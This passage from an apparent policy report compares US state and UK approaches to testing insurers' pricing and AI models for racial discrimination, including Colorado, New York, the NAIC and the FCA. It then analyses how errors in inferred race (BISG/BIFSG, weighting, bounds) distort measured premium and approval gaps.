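The Academy also asked why health history was not an allowed factor in the first regressions. Without it, a difference in health between groups would show up as a gap in approvals. The Academy thought the permanent insurance category combined products with quite different prices, such as whole life and universal life, and it asked what small insurers should do if they had too few applicants of each race. It nonetheless supported Colorado's general aim and asked for flexibility to adopt better methods as they appeared.

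On June 17, 2024, the ACLI presented its own version of the regulation, which kept testing by race. According to comments by the American Academy of Actuaries (2024), the proposal would have required insurers to infer race, screen their models' outcomes, look for the variables that contributed to a disparity and remedy the problem. The main difference was that Colorado had prescribed BIFSG, while the ACLI's version let an insurer choose one or more methods, guided by frequently asked questions that the Division was to publish.

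The Academy liked this flexibility, especially the chance to run several methods and look at the range of results, which is sensible. But an insurer could also run several methods and report only the one with the smallest gap, so a flexible rule would need to require insurers to disclose every method they ran.

The counter-draft did not define "model outcome", the quantity that insurers were to screen. The Academy asked for a definition because, if the outcome already reflected factors such as age, the formula might adjust for them twice. It also wanted insurers to look only for variables that contributed "materially" to unfair discrimination, a qualification that Colorado's original lacked. It doubted that Colorado produced enough life insurance applications to give a statistically significant result once an insurer had divided them by product and underwriting method.

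### Colorado's unfinished rule

Colorado has since extended the governance duties related to the test to more insurers, but it has not adopted the test itself. Regulation 10-1-1, which took effect for life insurers in November 2023, covers governance, meaning how a company supervises its models. The Division approved an extension to auto and health insurers on August 20, 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), and the extension took effect on October 15, 2025.

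The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires insurers that use external consumer data to have a framework for determining whether using the data may lead to unfair discrimination by race. The board or one of its committees must oversee the framework. The insurer must keep an inventory of its data and models, monitor how the models perform, and take responsibility for data and models it buys from vendors. For auto insurers, the data covered include credit scores, location, and telematics (records of how a customer drives). A health insurer that uses such data or models in deciding whether to refuse treatment must make a medical provider ultimately responsible for the decision.

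Section 5.A.11 requires insurers to describe the testing they conduct "pursuant to requirements established by the Division". The Colorado Division of Insurance had not established any, so insurers asked what they should write. The Division answered in Bulletin B-10.004. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), reissued that October, excused life insurers from describing their tests only in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and the Division expected descriptions after that. The version of June 10, 2026 dropped the deadline. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, auto and health insurers and lasts, for each line of business, until the Division formally adopts testing rules.

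Five years after the statute, Colorado insurers had to document who was responsible for preventing racial discrimination but did not have to report any measurement of it. The statute's prohibition still applied, and insurers could test voluntarily. But without a common test, the Division could not compare insurers, and enabling that comparison had been a main reason to prescribe BIFSG.

### New York's three steps

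New York's Department of Financial Services took a different approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, adopted on July 11, 2024. The letter sets out what the department expects of insurers that use external consumer data or AI in underwriting and pricing. It covers every line of insurance but not claims, so it would not apply to conduct like that alleged against State Farm.

Alvarez and colleagues describe an assessment in three steps:

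1. The insurer checks whether its data or models have a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers in a protected class. If they do not, the assessment can end.
2. If they do, it looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. Without one, it must change the model and start again.
3. If there is a reason, it searches for a less discriminatory method that would reasonably meet its business needs. If it finds one, it changes the model and begins again at the first step. If it finds none, it may keep the model but must repeat the search at least once a year.

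Under this approach, an insurer can use cost to justify a gap only after measuring the gap, and the insurer still has duties even if the justification is good.

The first step applies to any protected class whose membership can be determined from the insurer's existing data or "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies". The department mentions BISG as a possible method without endorsing it, and does not expect insurers to collect more data. Because every insurer has names and addresses, few could argue convincingly that they cannot infer race. An insurer with no data on religion or disability could reasonably leave those out, so the test mainly covers the attributes easiest to infer.

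The invented auto insurer shows how hard the third step can be. Among low-mileage customers, group B pays $40 more than group A on average. The insurer justifies this by showing that customers with poor credit cost $100 more. It then considers dropping the surcharge for poor credit and charging every low-mileage customer $336, which would close the gap and still cover these customers' total costs. But a competitor that based its prices on credit could win over the customers with good credit by offering them $300.

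Suppose the insurer instead looks for a more accurate variable and finds that heavy traffic explains the accidents. If it charges for traffic, nobody pays extra because of a proxy any more, but low-mileage customers in group A now pay $240 and those in group B pay $480, which widens the gap from $40 to $240. The step calls for a less discriminatory method, and this one qualifies only if discrimination means a proxy effect rather than a difference in averages.

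New York sets no numerical threshold for unfair discrimination. It encourages insurers to use several measures and expects them to test a model before using it, at regular intervals afterwards and whenever they make a material change. The department can examine the records. Leaving out a threshold avoids the arbitrary cut-offs in Colorado's draft, but two insurers with the same gap could reach opposite conclusions and both have records that support them. Insurers also have to request confidential treatment of what they submit, and the letter guarantees none beyond the exceptions in the state's freedom of information law. A company that fears the consequences of measuring its own disparities therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly.

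### The NAIC's questionnaire

The NAIC cannot make law for the states, so it writes model laws and bulletins for them to adopt. According to Carrier Management (2023), its December 2023 bulletin advises insurers to make sure that decisions made or supported by AI are accurate and comply with unfair trade practice laws, and lists the documents a regulator may ask for. The bulletin also calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing AI. Alvarez and colleagues report that 13 jurisdictions had adopted it with few or no changes by July 2024.

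The NAIC wrote the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners check such programmes. Its four exhibits cover, in order, the number of AI systems a company has, its governance, its individual high-risk models, and the data they use. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the NAIC changed the name to reduce confusion about the document's purpose, as it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

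No exhibit includes a request for approval rates or premiums by race, and none mentions BISG. At the December 2025 meeting, Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative at the NAIC, was concerned that the list of relevant laws did not mention unfair discrimination. Amanda Theisen, an Iowa regulator, replied that the reference to unfair trade practices covered it. That may be legally correct, but insurers can learn little from that reference about what to measure.

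Version 5.0, in the August 2026 materials of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), is slightly more explicit. In the exhibit on high-risk models, insurers are to discuss how they test a model's outputs, with unfair discrimination listed as one example alongside accuracy and drift (the decline in a model's performance as conditions change). A company could fill in this box by comparing outcomes by inferred race or by merely confirming that race is not among the model's inputs. The company also sets its own criteria for high-risk models, although regulators can ask how it decided.

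The fourth exhibit remained despite the ACLI's request to delete it. It lists 25 types of data, including "Age, Gender, Ethnicity/Race", education, criminal convictions and the demographic make-up of an area. The entry for race will usually be blank. The entries for location, income and insurance scores are more useful to an examiner because they point to possible proxies.

Twelve states took part in the pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that in December 2025 regulators expected ten insurers to participate. The states began work in March 2026 and met almost weekly. Some used the questions in an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate survey.

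The pilot results that the working group reported in August were more about the document than the insurers. Companies and regulators had found some definitions unclear, so version 5.0 defines "direct consumer impact" and explains how to decide what is material. It also asks insurers to list their models and explain how they keep the models' decisions understandable. The working group did not announce how many participating insurers tested outcomes by race, or what they found.

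The most important change for an audit is that version 5.0 of the questionnaire counts ordinary rating regressions (generalised linear models) separately and warns that they too can cause unfair discrimination. An earlier version left them out, as Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies pointed out in December. Without the change, an insurer could have kept its main pricing formula out of the inquiry because it used an older method. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* presents the change as a widening of the project.

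The pilot was due to run through September. The timetable allowed 30 days for public comment on version 5.0 and 14 days for comment on version 6.0, due in October. The NAIC was due to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its national meeting in November 2026. Adoption would give examiners a common set of questions, but according to the text, the questions about governance programmes create no new requirements for those programmes.

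### Federal pressure

Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and rules that impose liability for disparate impact. While the order remains in force, a federal case like the one against the auto lender Ally is much less likely.

The order has less effect on insurance because it applies to federal agencies and does not bind state insurance departments or private plaintiffs. It also cannot change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. The surviving claim in *Huskey v. State Farm* relies on that Act.

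A second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, asserted federal authority over the regulation of AI, according to Respan (2026), a software vendor. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress had not passed a law that would. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) found in June 2026 that Congress had stalled and that states were increasingly passing rules despite the president's warning.

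The McCarran-Ferguson Act, which State Farm invoked in its own defence, also gives insurance regulators a protection that other state agencies lack. Under the Act, a federal AI law that did not mention insurers might leave Colorado's and New York's rules in force, though Congress could write a law that names insurers. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California, one of the pilot states, was still expanding its inquiries in November 2026, when it asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop.

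## UK conduct rules: a duty to monitor outcomes without a prescribed method

US regulators disagree about which test to impose on insurers. In the UK, the FCA already requires insurers to monitor whether any group of their customers gets worse outcomes than another, but lets them choose the method. This requirement is part of the Consumer Duty, a set of conduct standards for financial firms that took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for closed ones. The Duty covers prices and customer support, and unlike New York's letter, it also covers claims handling, the kind of conduct at issue in *Huskey v. State Farm*.

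Alongside the conduct rules, the Equality Act 2010 determines which differences in treatment are illegal, and data protection law limits the information an insurer can use to look for them.

### What the Consumer Duty requires

The binding rules are in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*. An insurer's monitoring must enable it to identify whether "any group of retail customers is experiencing different outcomes" from another group with the same product. If one group's outcomes are worse, the insurer must take "appropriate action". The rules do not list the groups to compare, mention protected attributes or set a threshold above which a difference matters.

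In *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*, the FCA says it expects firms' monitoring to show where customers who share a protected attribute get worse outcomes than others. An insurer may decide that a difference is compatible with the Duty, for instance because the insurer prices by risk, but it must be able to give the FCA evidence for this. At least once a year, its board must also review an assessment that covers whether any group is getting worse outcomes, and why.

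The FCA's guidance does not require an insurer to ask customers about their ethnicity or collect any other new data on protected attributes. If the insurer already collects such data, the FCA expects it to compare outcomes between groups "where possible". Otherwise it can run focus groups, work with consumer organisations, check its sales and claims processes for obstacles, or ask staff networks about their experiences. The FCA says a customer's name and postcode might serve as a proxy for ethnicity "in certain circumstances", but it does not specify the circumstances, a tool or an acceptable error rate.

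Most of these alternatives cannot detect a difference in price. A member of a focus group knows her own premium but not what similar customers pay. She is a better source on claims, because she can describe how often the insurer asked her for more documents.

The FCA asks more of firms on vulnerability than on protected attributes. Vulnerability includes ill health, bereavement and low financial resilience. The FCA wants vulnerable customers to get outcomes "as good as those for other consumers" and expects firms to set up systems for customers to disclose their needs. For people who share a protected attribute, it wants good outcomes "consistent with the Equality Act 2010", which allows some differences.

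### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. An insurer that charged a customer more because she was Black would break the law even if it could prove that Black customers cost more to insure. Indirect discrimination occurs when a firm applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, and the firm cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

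UK insurers have mostly responded to the charge of direct discrimination. They deny setting prices by ethnicity, and James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers told Auto Express that the Act prohibits the practice. An insurer could truthfully deny this and still discriminate indirectly, because charging by postcode applies to everyone but may put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage.

Such an insurer would have to justify the rule. Matching premiums to expected claims is a plausible legitimate aim, but the rule must also be proportionate. A court would normally consider whether the insurer could have achieved the aim in a less harmful way, which is close to the third step of New York's assessment.

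The Act also has exceptions for insurers, in a part of Schedule 3 headed *Insurance and other financial services*.

| Attribute | Exception for a policy sold today | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Any use of age to assess risk must rest on relevant information from a reasonably reliable source |
| Disability | Yes | The same, and the treatment itself must be reasonable |
| Sex, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity | No | |
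| Race, religion or belief, sexual orientation | No | |

Insurers used to be able to charge men and women different premiums if reliable data supported the difference. The European Court of Justice ruled against this practice in 2011, and the government removed the exception that allowed it from the schedule *Services and public functions*, with effect from 21 December 2012.

One exception in the Equality Act 2010 covers race and seven other attributes, but only for policies that predate the exception and that the insurer has not renewed or reviewed since. Car and home policies usually renew every year, so this exception can matter only for long-term contracts such as life insurance. Another exception covers insurance that employers arrange for their staff. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the employer, not the insurer, is then responsible for ensuring that the benefits comply with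 the law.

An insurer has no special defence for a price difference by ethnicity. It can defend an indirect difference only by arguing that the difference is proportionate, whereas a specific exception lets it rely on risk data for age and disability.

### When an insurer may collect or infer ethnicity

UK data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as special category data, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, explains in *Special category data* that an organisation using such data needs a lawful basis, as for any personal data, and must also meet one of ten further conditions. One is explicit consent, which would suit an insurer that asks customers for their ethnicity and tells them why.

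Another condition does not depend on consent. Under paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation may use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation where this is necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. It has three limits:

- The organisation may not use the data for decisions about a particular person.
- The use must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress.
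- A person can give written notice to stop, and the organisation must comply within a reasonable time.

The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* applies this condition to an automated decision. In its example, an employer asks a sample of applicants for their religion and compares their scores to check whether CV-scoring software disadvantages people of certain religions. An insurer could do the same with a claims model, which weakens any argument that privacy law prevents UK insurers from testing. Testing by age is easier still, since age is not special category data.

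The ban on individual decisions would make it harder for an insurer to compensate customers after finding a disparity. In the Ally case, US agencies had to work out which borrowers should receive compensation. A UK insurer could not rely on paragraph 8 to refund customers according to their ethnicity and would need another condition, such as explicit consent. Correcting the model is easier, because the ICO does not regard retraining as a decision about an individual. An insurer also has a good argument that it could use monitoring data to calculate the "aware" premium described at the start of this report, because that premium charges people the same whatever their group.

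The ICO treats inferred ethnicity much like declared ethnicity. Holding a list of customers' names does not require a special condition, even though many names suggest an ethnicity. According to the ICO's *What is special category data?*, an organisation does need one if it intends to infer ethnicity from the names, "regardless of how confident you are that the inference is correct". The ICO revised this guidance in April 2024 to stop treating certainty as a relevant factor, though it said its policy had not changed. An insurer that gave a customer a 68% probability of being Black, rather than a hard label, would therefore still need the same kind of legal condition as one that had asked her.

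Paragraph 8 can also cover inference, but its right to object is less useful there because customers seldom know that an insurer is inferring their ethnicity. Leaving an ethnicity question blank probably doesn't count as the written notice that the paragraph requires, so the insurer might lawfully infer what the customer chose not to reveal. The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* accepts that proxies are useful for detecting bias but warns of damaging inaccuracies and risks to privacy.

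A pricing model could also infer ethnicity without anyone intending it, for instance by combining postcode with other inputs while predicting claims. The ICO wants organisations that use machine learning to assess this possibility and keep monitoring it. If a model makes such inferences, the organisation needs a special category condition for them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI in recruitment* (2025) reports that ICO audits found recruitment tools might be inferring sensitive characteristics. An insurer would find it hard to check its model for such inferences without some data on ethnicity, so data protection law can also be a reason to collect it.

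### Why BISG does not transfer

BISG needs data on the ethnic make-up of each surname and each small area. The UK census provides the area data, but the Office for National Statistics does not publish a counterpart to the US surname list. The US list would be a poor substitute because it describes people in the United States. It works best for Hispanic people, who have no separate category in the UK census. The US method also puts Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people in one group and Black African and Black Caribbean people in another, while the UK census counts each separately.

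UK name classifiers usually look up a person's first name and surname, assign the person to a cultural or linguistic group based on the names' origins, and then translate that group into a census category. One commercial classifier, Origins, has about 250 groups, which Phillips and Webber combined into 17 census categories for their study of motor premiums. Onomap, from University College London, builds its groups partly from which first names and surnames tend to occur together.

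The origin of a customer's name can differ from their ethnicity. Campbell is a Scottish surname that is also very common in Jamaica, so a classifier may well label a Black Caribbean customer named David Campbell as white. It is more likely to recognise a Nigerian surname. An insurer using such a tool would tend to identify its Black African customers but miss many of its Black Caribbean ones, and a single average for "Black" customers would hide this difference.

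Researchers at University College London have also used the statistics office's secure facility to link names to the ethnic groups people chose in the 2011 census. These self-declared groups are a better basis for estimating ethnicity than the origin of a name. But, as with BISG, an insurer would still need some declared data of its own to check the results.

Phillips and Webber used names to estimate the non-white share of each postcode area's population, then compared these shares with average premiums, without classifying policyholders. A postcode area typically contains hundreds of thousands of people (LU covers Luton and the towns around it), far more than the small areas in the FCA's research. Classifying names therefore did not protect their study from the ecological fallacy.

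An insurer could do better by running its own customer list through a classifier and comparing premiums directly. Frazer-Nash's *Technical study on the feasibility of using proxy methods for bias monitoring* reviewed the proxy methods available in the UK for this and whether organisations could use them while preserving privacy. The FCA has not endorsed any of them, so two insurers could use different classifiers and get results that aren't comparable.

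### What the FCA found when it looked

In December 2023, the FCA asked 20 larger insurance firms for their latest board or committee reports on customer outcomes. The review it published in 2024 found that firms did not consistently monitor distinct groups of customers. Some reported how many product reviews were overdue but little about what the reviews had found. The firms that did compare groups looked at age, residency status or how long people had been customers, and found differences that led to further analysis or action. The published findings do not mention ethnicity.

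These papers date from the first few months of the Duty, and a board paper does not contain everything a company knows. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) is more recent but covers firms across financial services, 56 of which answered a survey. It does not mention ethnicity either, and it again found limited evidence of how outcomes differed between groups. One firm grouped all its vulnerable customers together because it had too few to separate those with health problems from those with money problems.

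The FCA had also asked major motor insurers how they knew that their prices did not discriminate unlawfully. According to Barakov and colleagues, the insurers replied that they neither collect data on race or ethnicity nor use it in pricing, and they described the steps they take to avoid discrimination. The FCA saw no sign of illegal pricing in the replies but decided to examine the pricing data itself.

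The result was the neighbourhood study described earlier, which left an unexplained difference of £28 in Luton. It used data from insurers with 57% of the motor market by premium. The researchers began with 12.6 million policies and discarded about half, mostly through data quality checks. The remaining policies underrepresented areas with many minority residents. Most areas had too few people from any single minority for a reliable estimate, so the main analysis combined Asian, Black, mixed and other groups. An exploratory analysis of the separate groups did not change the conclusions.

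The £28 is the average extra amount customers pay in Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority backgrounds, compared with a hypothetical area that is entirely white but otherwise similar. Either every customer pays £28 more, or only minority customers pay more, in which case they pay about £65 each if they also make up 43% of policyholders. The insurers' account of their pricing makes the first reading more likely, but the data cannot confirm it.

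An FCA summary of the research states that relative risks "account for the overwhelming difference in prices" between areas. Barakov and colleagues are more careful and describe their analysis as "descriptive and not causal". They also found that the association between minority population and price was weaker in urban areas than in rural ones, a difference that a single national estimate would not show.

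Berry (2026), in *FCA's regulatory priorities for insurance 2026*, reports that the FCA will evaluate how insurers use AI in underwriting, claims and customer services. Berry's account does not include a test comparing outcomes by ethnicity, though underwriting models would be a natural place for one. The FCA is also encouraging insurers to experiment with AI and plans to delete three of the data returns they file on pricing practices.

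### Flexible or evasive

Firms of different sizes need different methods. Suppose a small insurer knows the ethnicity of all 2,000 of its customers, and 200 are from minority backgrounds. If premiums typically vary by about £400 around the average, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups' average premiums is about £58 either way, so the insurer could not detect a gap of £28. With a million customers in the same proportions, the margin is about £3. If both companies had to run the same test, the small one would spend money and learn very little.

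Different products may also need different tests. Comparing prices by ethnicity might suit car insurance, while a travel insurer might learn more from the claims it refuses. Colorado's draft shows the danger of choosing one test too early, since its regressions could have missed a variable that was purely a proxy for a protected attribute and flagged a harmless one. The FCA can ask an insurer to justify its method without having to defend a formula of its own.

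The FCA's own findings are the best evidence against leaving so much to insurers. One weakness it found in its 2024 review was that some firms' reports did not show whether customers of different ages got good value. Car and life insurers know their customers' ages, and using them raises none of the legal difficulties that using ethnicity does, so missing data and privacy law cannot fully explain the omission. Some firms apparently did not compare age groups because nobody had specifically told them to.

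The guidance also gives insurers a reason not to collect ethnicity data if they worry about what it might show. An insurer that holds the data is expected to use it, while one that does not can run a focus group instead.

This argument is much stronger against large insurers than small ones. The guidance suggests that firms ask whether they analyse outcomes in as much detail as sales. A motor insurer that prices thousands of neighbourhoods differently can match them to free census data and compare both premiums and claims, as the FCA did. The FCA could require this of insurers above a certain size and let smaller ones choose their own method.

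The FCA is moving away from prescriptive rules. In *Our Consumer Duty focus areas* (2025), it says it is relying on the Duty as much as possible "rather than creating new prescriptive rules". In June 2026, it proposed to reduce the information that firms gather from one another when several of them design and sell a product, as insurers and brokers do. It rejected a prescribed dataset for all markets, partly because that could limit innovation. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the FCA expects to publish final rules in the first quarter of 2027.

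## How errors in inferred race change the measured gap

A method of inferring race can be right about nearly everyone and still estimate a gap poorly. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and the 30 in group B each pay $100 a year more than everyone else. A classifier labels 30 people as group B but is right about only 15 of them. It makes 30 mistakes, 15 in each direction, so it is 97% accurate. But half the people it labels B pay the lower premium, and the measured gap is about $48 instead of $100.

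With two groups and errors unrelated to price, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between group B's share of the people labelled B and its share of the people labelled A. Here that difference is 50% minus 1.5%, or 48.5%. It can't exceed one, so these errors never make a gap look bigger, although errors related to price can.

### Labels that mix the groups

Xin and colleagues had names and self-reported race for 1.85 million licensed drivers on the North Carolina voter roll, all in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. They gave each driver the average car insurance premium for that ZIP code, age and sex, then used BIFSG to infer each driver's most probable race. By self-reported race, Black drivers paid $2.655 a month more than white drivers.

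BIFSG labelled 81% of the drivers correctly. Of the drivers it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and the paper gives this figure as BIFSG's accuracy for Black voters. But BIFSG found only 64.7% of the Black drivers and labelled most of the other Black drivers white.

To see what this does to the gap, write β(k) for the amount by which group k's average premium exceeds the white average, and n(k→j) for the number of people in group k whom BIFSG labels j. If mislabelled people pay the average for their true group, the people labelled j pay this much more than the white average:

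m(j) = Σ n(k→j) β(k) ÷ Σ n(k→j),

where both sums run over all the true groups k. It is an average of the true group differences, weighted by who ended up under the label.

| True group | Monthly premium above white average | Share of those labelled Black | Share of those labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $0 | 21.6% | 86.1% |
| Black | $2.655 | 73.9% | 10.7% |
| Hispanic | $3.546 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
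| Asian | $2.041 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Other | $2.533 | 3.0% | 1.7% |

The formula gives an average of $2.084 for people labelled Black and $0.372 for those labelled white. The gap is $1.712, more than a third below the true gap of $2.655. The measured gap is smaller because mislabelled white drivers lower the first average and mislabelled Black drivers raise the second.

Xin and colleagues also prove that mixing the groups must shrink the spread of their averages if the errors balance, meaning that as many white people are labelled Black as Black people are labelled white. BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black drivers as white and 82,036 white drivers as Black. Xin and colleagues call these two flows "comparatively balanced", but the first is about 70% larger than the second.

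### Errors that follow the neighbourhood

When the researchers compared actual premiums by inferred race, the Black-white gap was $3.421. That is twice the $1.712 expected from mixing between the groups and 29% more than the true gap.

| Compared with white drivers | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.655 | $1.712 | $3.421 |
| Hispanic | $3.546 | $2.524 | $3.323 |
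| Asian | $2.041 | $1.677 | $1.765 |
| Other | $2.533 | $1.330 | $2.928 |

The mixing formula fails because mislabelled people do not pay the average premium of their true group. BIFSG uses the address, so it is most likely to label a white driver Black in a ZIP code where many Black people live, and premiums there tend to be higher. That driver therefore adds a high premium to the group labelled Black, while a Black driver labelled white in a mostly white ZIP code adds a low premium to the group labelled white. To some extent the labels sort people by neighbourhood instead of race, and in this case neighbourhood was more strongly related to price.

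A second analysis supports this account. In the average ZIP code, BIFSG labelled 541 too few people Black. For every 100 Black drivers a ZIP code had beyond its expected share, the number labelled Black rose by about 22 relative to the true number. (The paper defines the miscount with the opposite sign, but its results match its own totals only with the sign used here.) The miscounts and premium differences that remained after adjustment for racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment were still related to each other. For Black drivers, this relationship is significant only at the 5% level, with 100 ZIP codes, so it is weaker evidence than the other results.

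Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood hardship did not remove the error in the Black-white gap. With age and sex held constant, the gap was $2.550 by self-reported race and $3.263 by inferred race. Adding the three measures of neighbourhood hardship cut these to $1.736 and $2.272, so the inferred gap was still 31% too large. For Asian and Hispanic drivers, the adjusted gaps by inferred race were within about 5% of those by self-reported race. An auditor who saw only the inferred results could not tell which gaps to trust.

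The study's main limitation is that its premiums were quotes for one standard driver, with a clean record, good credit, minimum cover and a 2017 Honda Accord, so everyone of the same age and sex in a ZIP code got the same quote. Race could affect the price only through location, age and sex. This design builds in the link between errors in inferred race and prices that the study then finds. Real insurers also price on credit, claims and the car, which differ between people on the same street. The study is good evidence that location can inflate the measured gap, but the 29% figure does not apply to any insurer's actual portfolio.

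### When labels and weights mislead

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out whether inferring race overstates or understates the gap. Their examples concern loans, but the same problem would arise for an insurer deciding whether to accept applicants. Suppose a lender serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only each person's address. Hard labelling assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B. Weighting counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B, and each person in the poor one as 30% A and 70% B.

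| Lending policy | True gap in approvals | Hard labels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Approves group B 10 points more often than its neighbours | 10 points | 46 | 18 |
| Approves group A 10 points more often than its neighbours | 30 points | 54 | 22 |

In the second row, group A's approval rates are 70% in the rich area and 20% in the poor area. The third row, which is not in the paper, swaps the two groups' rates.

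Hard labels overstate the gap in all three rows because they credit group B with none of its members in the rich area. Weights are exactly right in the first row, where neighbours get the same treatment whatever their group. They go wrong only when neighbours are treated differently. For two groups and accurate probabilities, the error is

measured gap = true gap − E[p(1 − p)D] ÷ (π(1 − π)).

Here p is a person's probability of belonging to group B, D is the gap between the groups among people with the same name and address, π is group B's share of all customers, and E is the average over everyone. In the third row, p(1 − p) is 0.21 in both areas and D is 10 points. The correction is 2.1 ÷ 0.25, or 8.4 points, which reduces the gap from 30 points to 21.6.

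Weighting captures differences between places and names but misses much of the difference among people who share a place and name. It would probably have worked well on the North Carolina data, where neighbours of the same age and sex had identical premiums, but Xin and colleagues did not test it.

Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. They inferred race from the census tract alone, because the public file has no surnames. Labelling applicants with a race only when its probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants, and a stricter threshold made this worse. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without any label from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who still had labels lived in the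 most segregated tracts, where approval rates were lower. Weighting applicants by the probability of each race understated the gaps, because in most tracts lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

A lower threshold gave a smaller error, but Chen and colleagues warn against choosing one for that reason. Two opposite errors happened to cancel in these data and may not cancel elsewhere. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the thresholds could produce errors in either direction.

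This probably explains much of the auto lenders' complaint that BISG exaggerated disparities, because their study used an 80% threshold. The mortgage results don't show how large the errors are with full BISG, because they were produced without surnames, which would reduce the errors.

BISG appears to have understated a gap in small-business lending too. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) describes a study by Greenwald and colleagues of small-business loan applications made through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. The gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points with BISG weights and 2.3 points with race probabilities based on images of the applicants. The image-based figure also relies on inferred race, so the comparison does not prove that BISG missed two-fifths of the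 gap, but it fits the pattern in the mortgage data.

This undermines one of the better arguments for inferring race, that a single formula tests every insurer in the same way. Suppose two insurers operate in the same two neighbourhoods as before, and group B customers pay each of them $40 more on average. The first charges everyone in the poor area $100 extra. The second charges the same in both areas, but group B pays $40 more in each because of credit scores. Weighting by address gives a gap of $40 for the first insurer and about $6 for the second, so a regulator ranking them would conclude that the second was much fairer.

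### What the data alone can establish

An auditor who infers race works from two separate datasets. The insurer's file links names and addresses to outcomes, and the census tables link names and addresses to race. If 30% of the people with a certain name and address are Black, and the insurer declines 10% of that group, the declined applicants could all be Black or all be white. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that the gap cannot be determined without further assumptions, even with data on more customers, unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the outcome. They call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious" and calculate bounds on the gap instead.

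The calculation treats each combination of name and address separately. If a share p of the people with that combination belong to group B and a share q are declined, the share who belong to group B and are declined is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Adding up these minimums and maximums across all combinations gives the lowest and highest possible gaps.

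Suppose an insurer declines 50 of 1,000 applicants whose names and addresses suggest group A, and 150 of another 1,000 whose names and addresses suggest group B.

| Group B's share of the two sets of applicants | Weighted estimate of the gap | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 80% | 7 points | −18 points | 22 points |
| 1% and 99% | 10 points | 8 points | 12 points |

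In the first row, the weighted estimate suggests that the insurer declines group B more often, but the data are also consistent with a large gap in the opposite direction. In the second row, group B fares worse under any assumption about the people behind each name. These bounds, like the range left by people who decline to state their group, exclude sampling error, which the auditor has to add separately.

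Real proxies for race tend to resemble the first row. When Kallus and colleagues applied the method to mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies, the bounds were wide. Assuming that the relationship changes smoothly with income narrowed them only slightly. In a medical example, where genetic data predicted race very well, the bounds were narrow. Bounds from BISG with a surname and a block group would fall somewhere between these two cases, and would be more useful for Hispanic customers than for Black customers.

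The bounds are the most cautious of these methods, but they still assume that the race probabilities are correct for the insurer's own customers. They also allow for very implausible patterns, such as an insurer that declines only the white people in every Black neighbourhood. An auditor who has good reasons to exclude such patterns need not treat every point estimate as spurious.

### Repairs and what they assume

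The most promising correction compares people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose an area's customers are all either Black or white. 1,000 of them have a surname shared by people there who are 20% Black, and they pay $520 on average. Another 1,000 have a surname shared by people there who are 70% Black, and they pay $570 on average. The average premium rises by $50 when the Black share rises by 50 percentage points, so it would rise by $100 if the share went from 0% to 100%. By this estimate, white customers would pay $500 on average and Black customers $600. Weighting each customer's premium by the probability that the customer is Black or white would instead give a gap of about $25.

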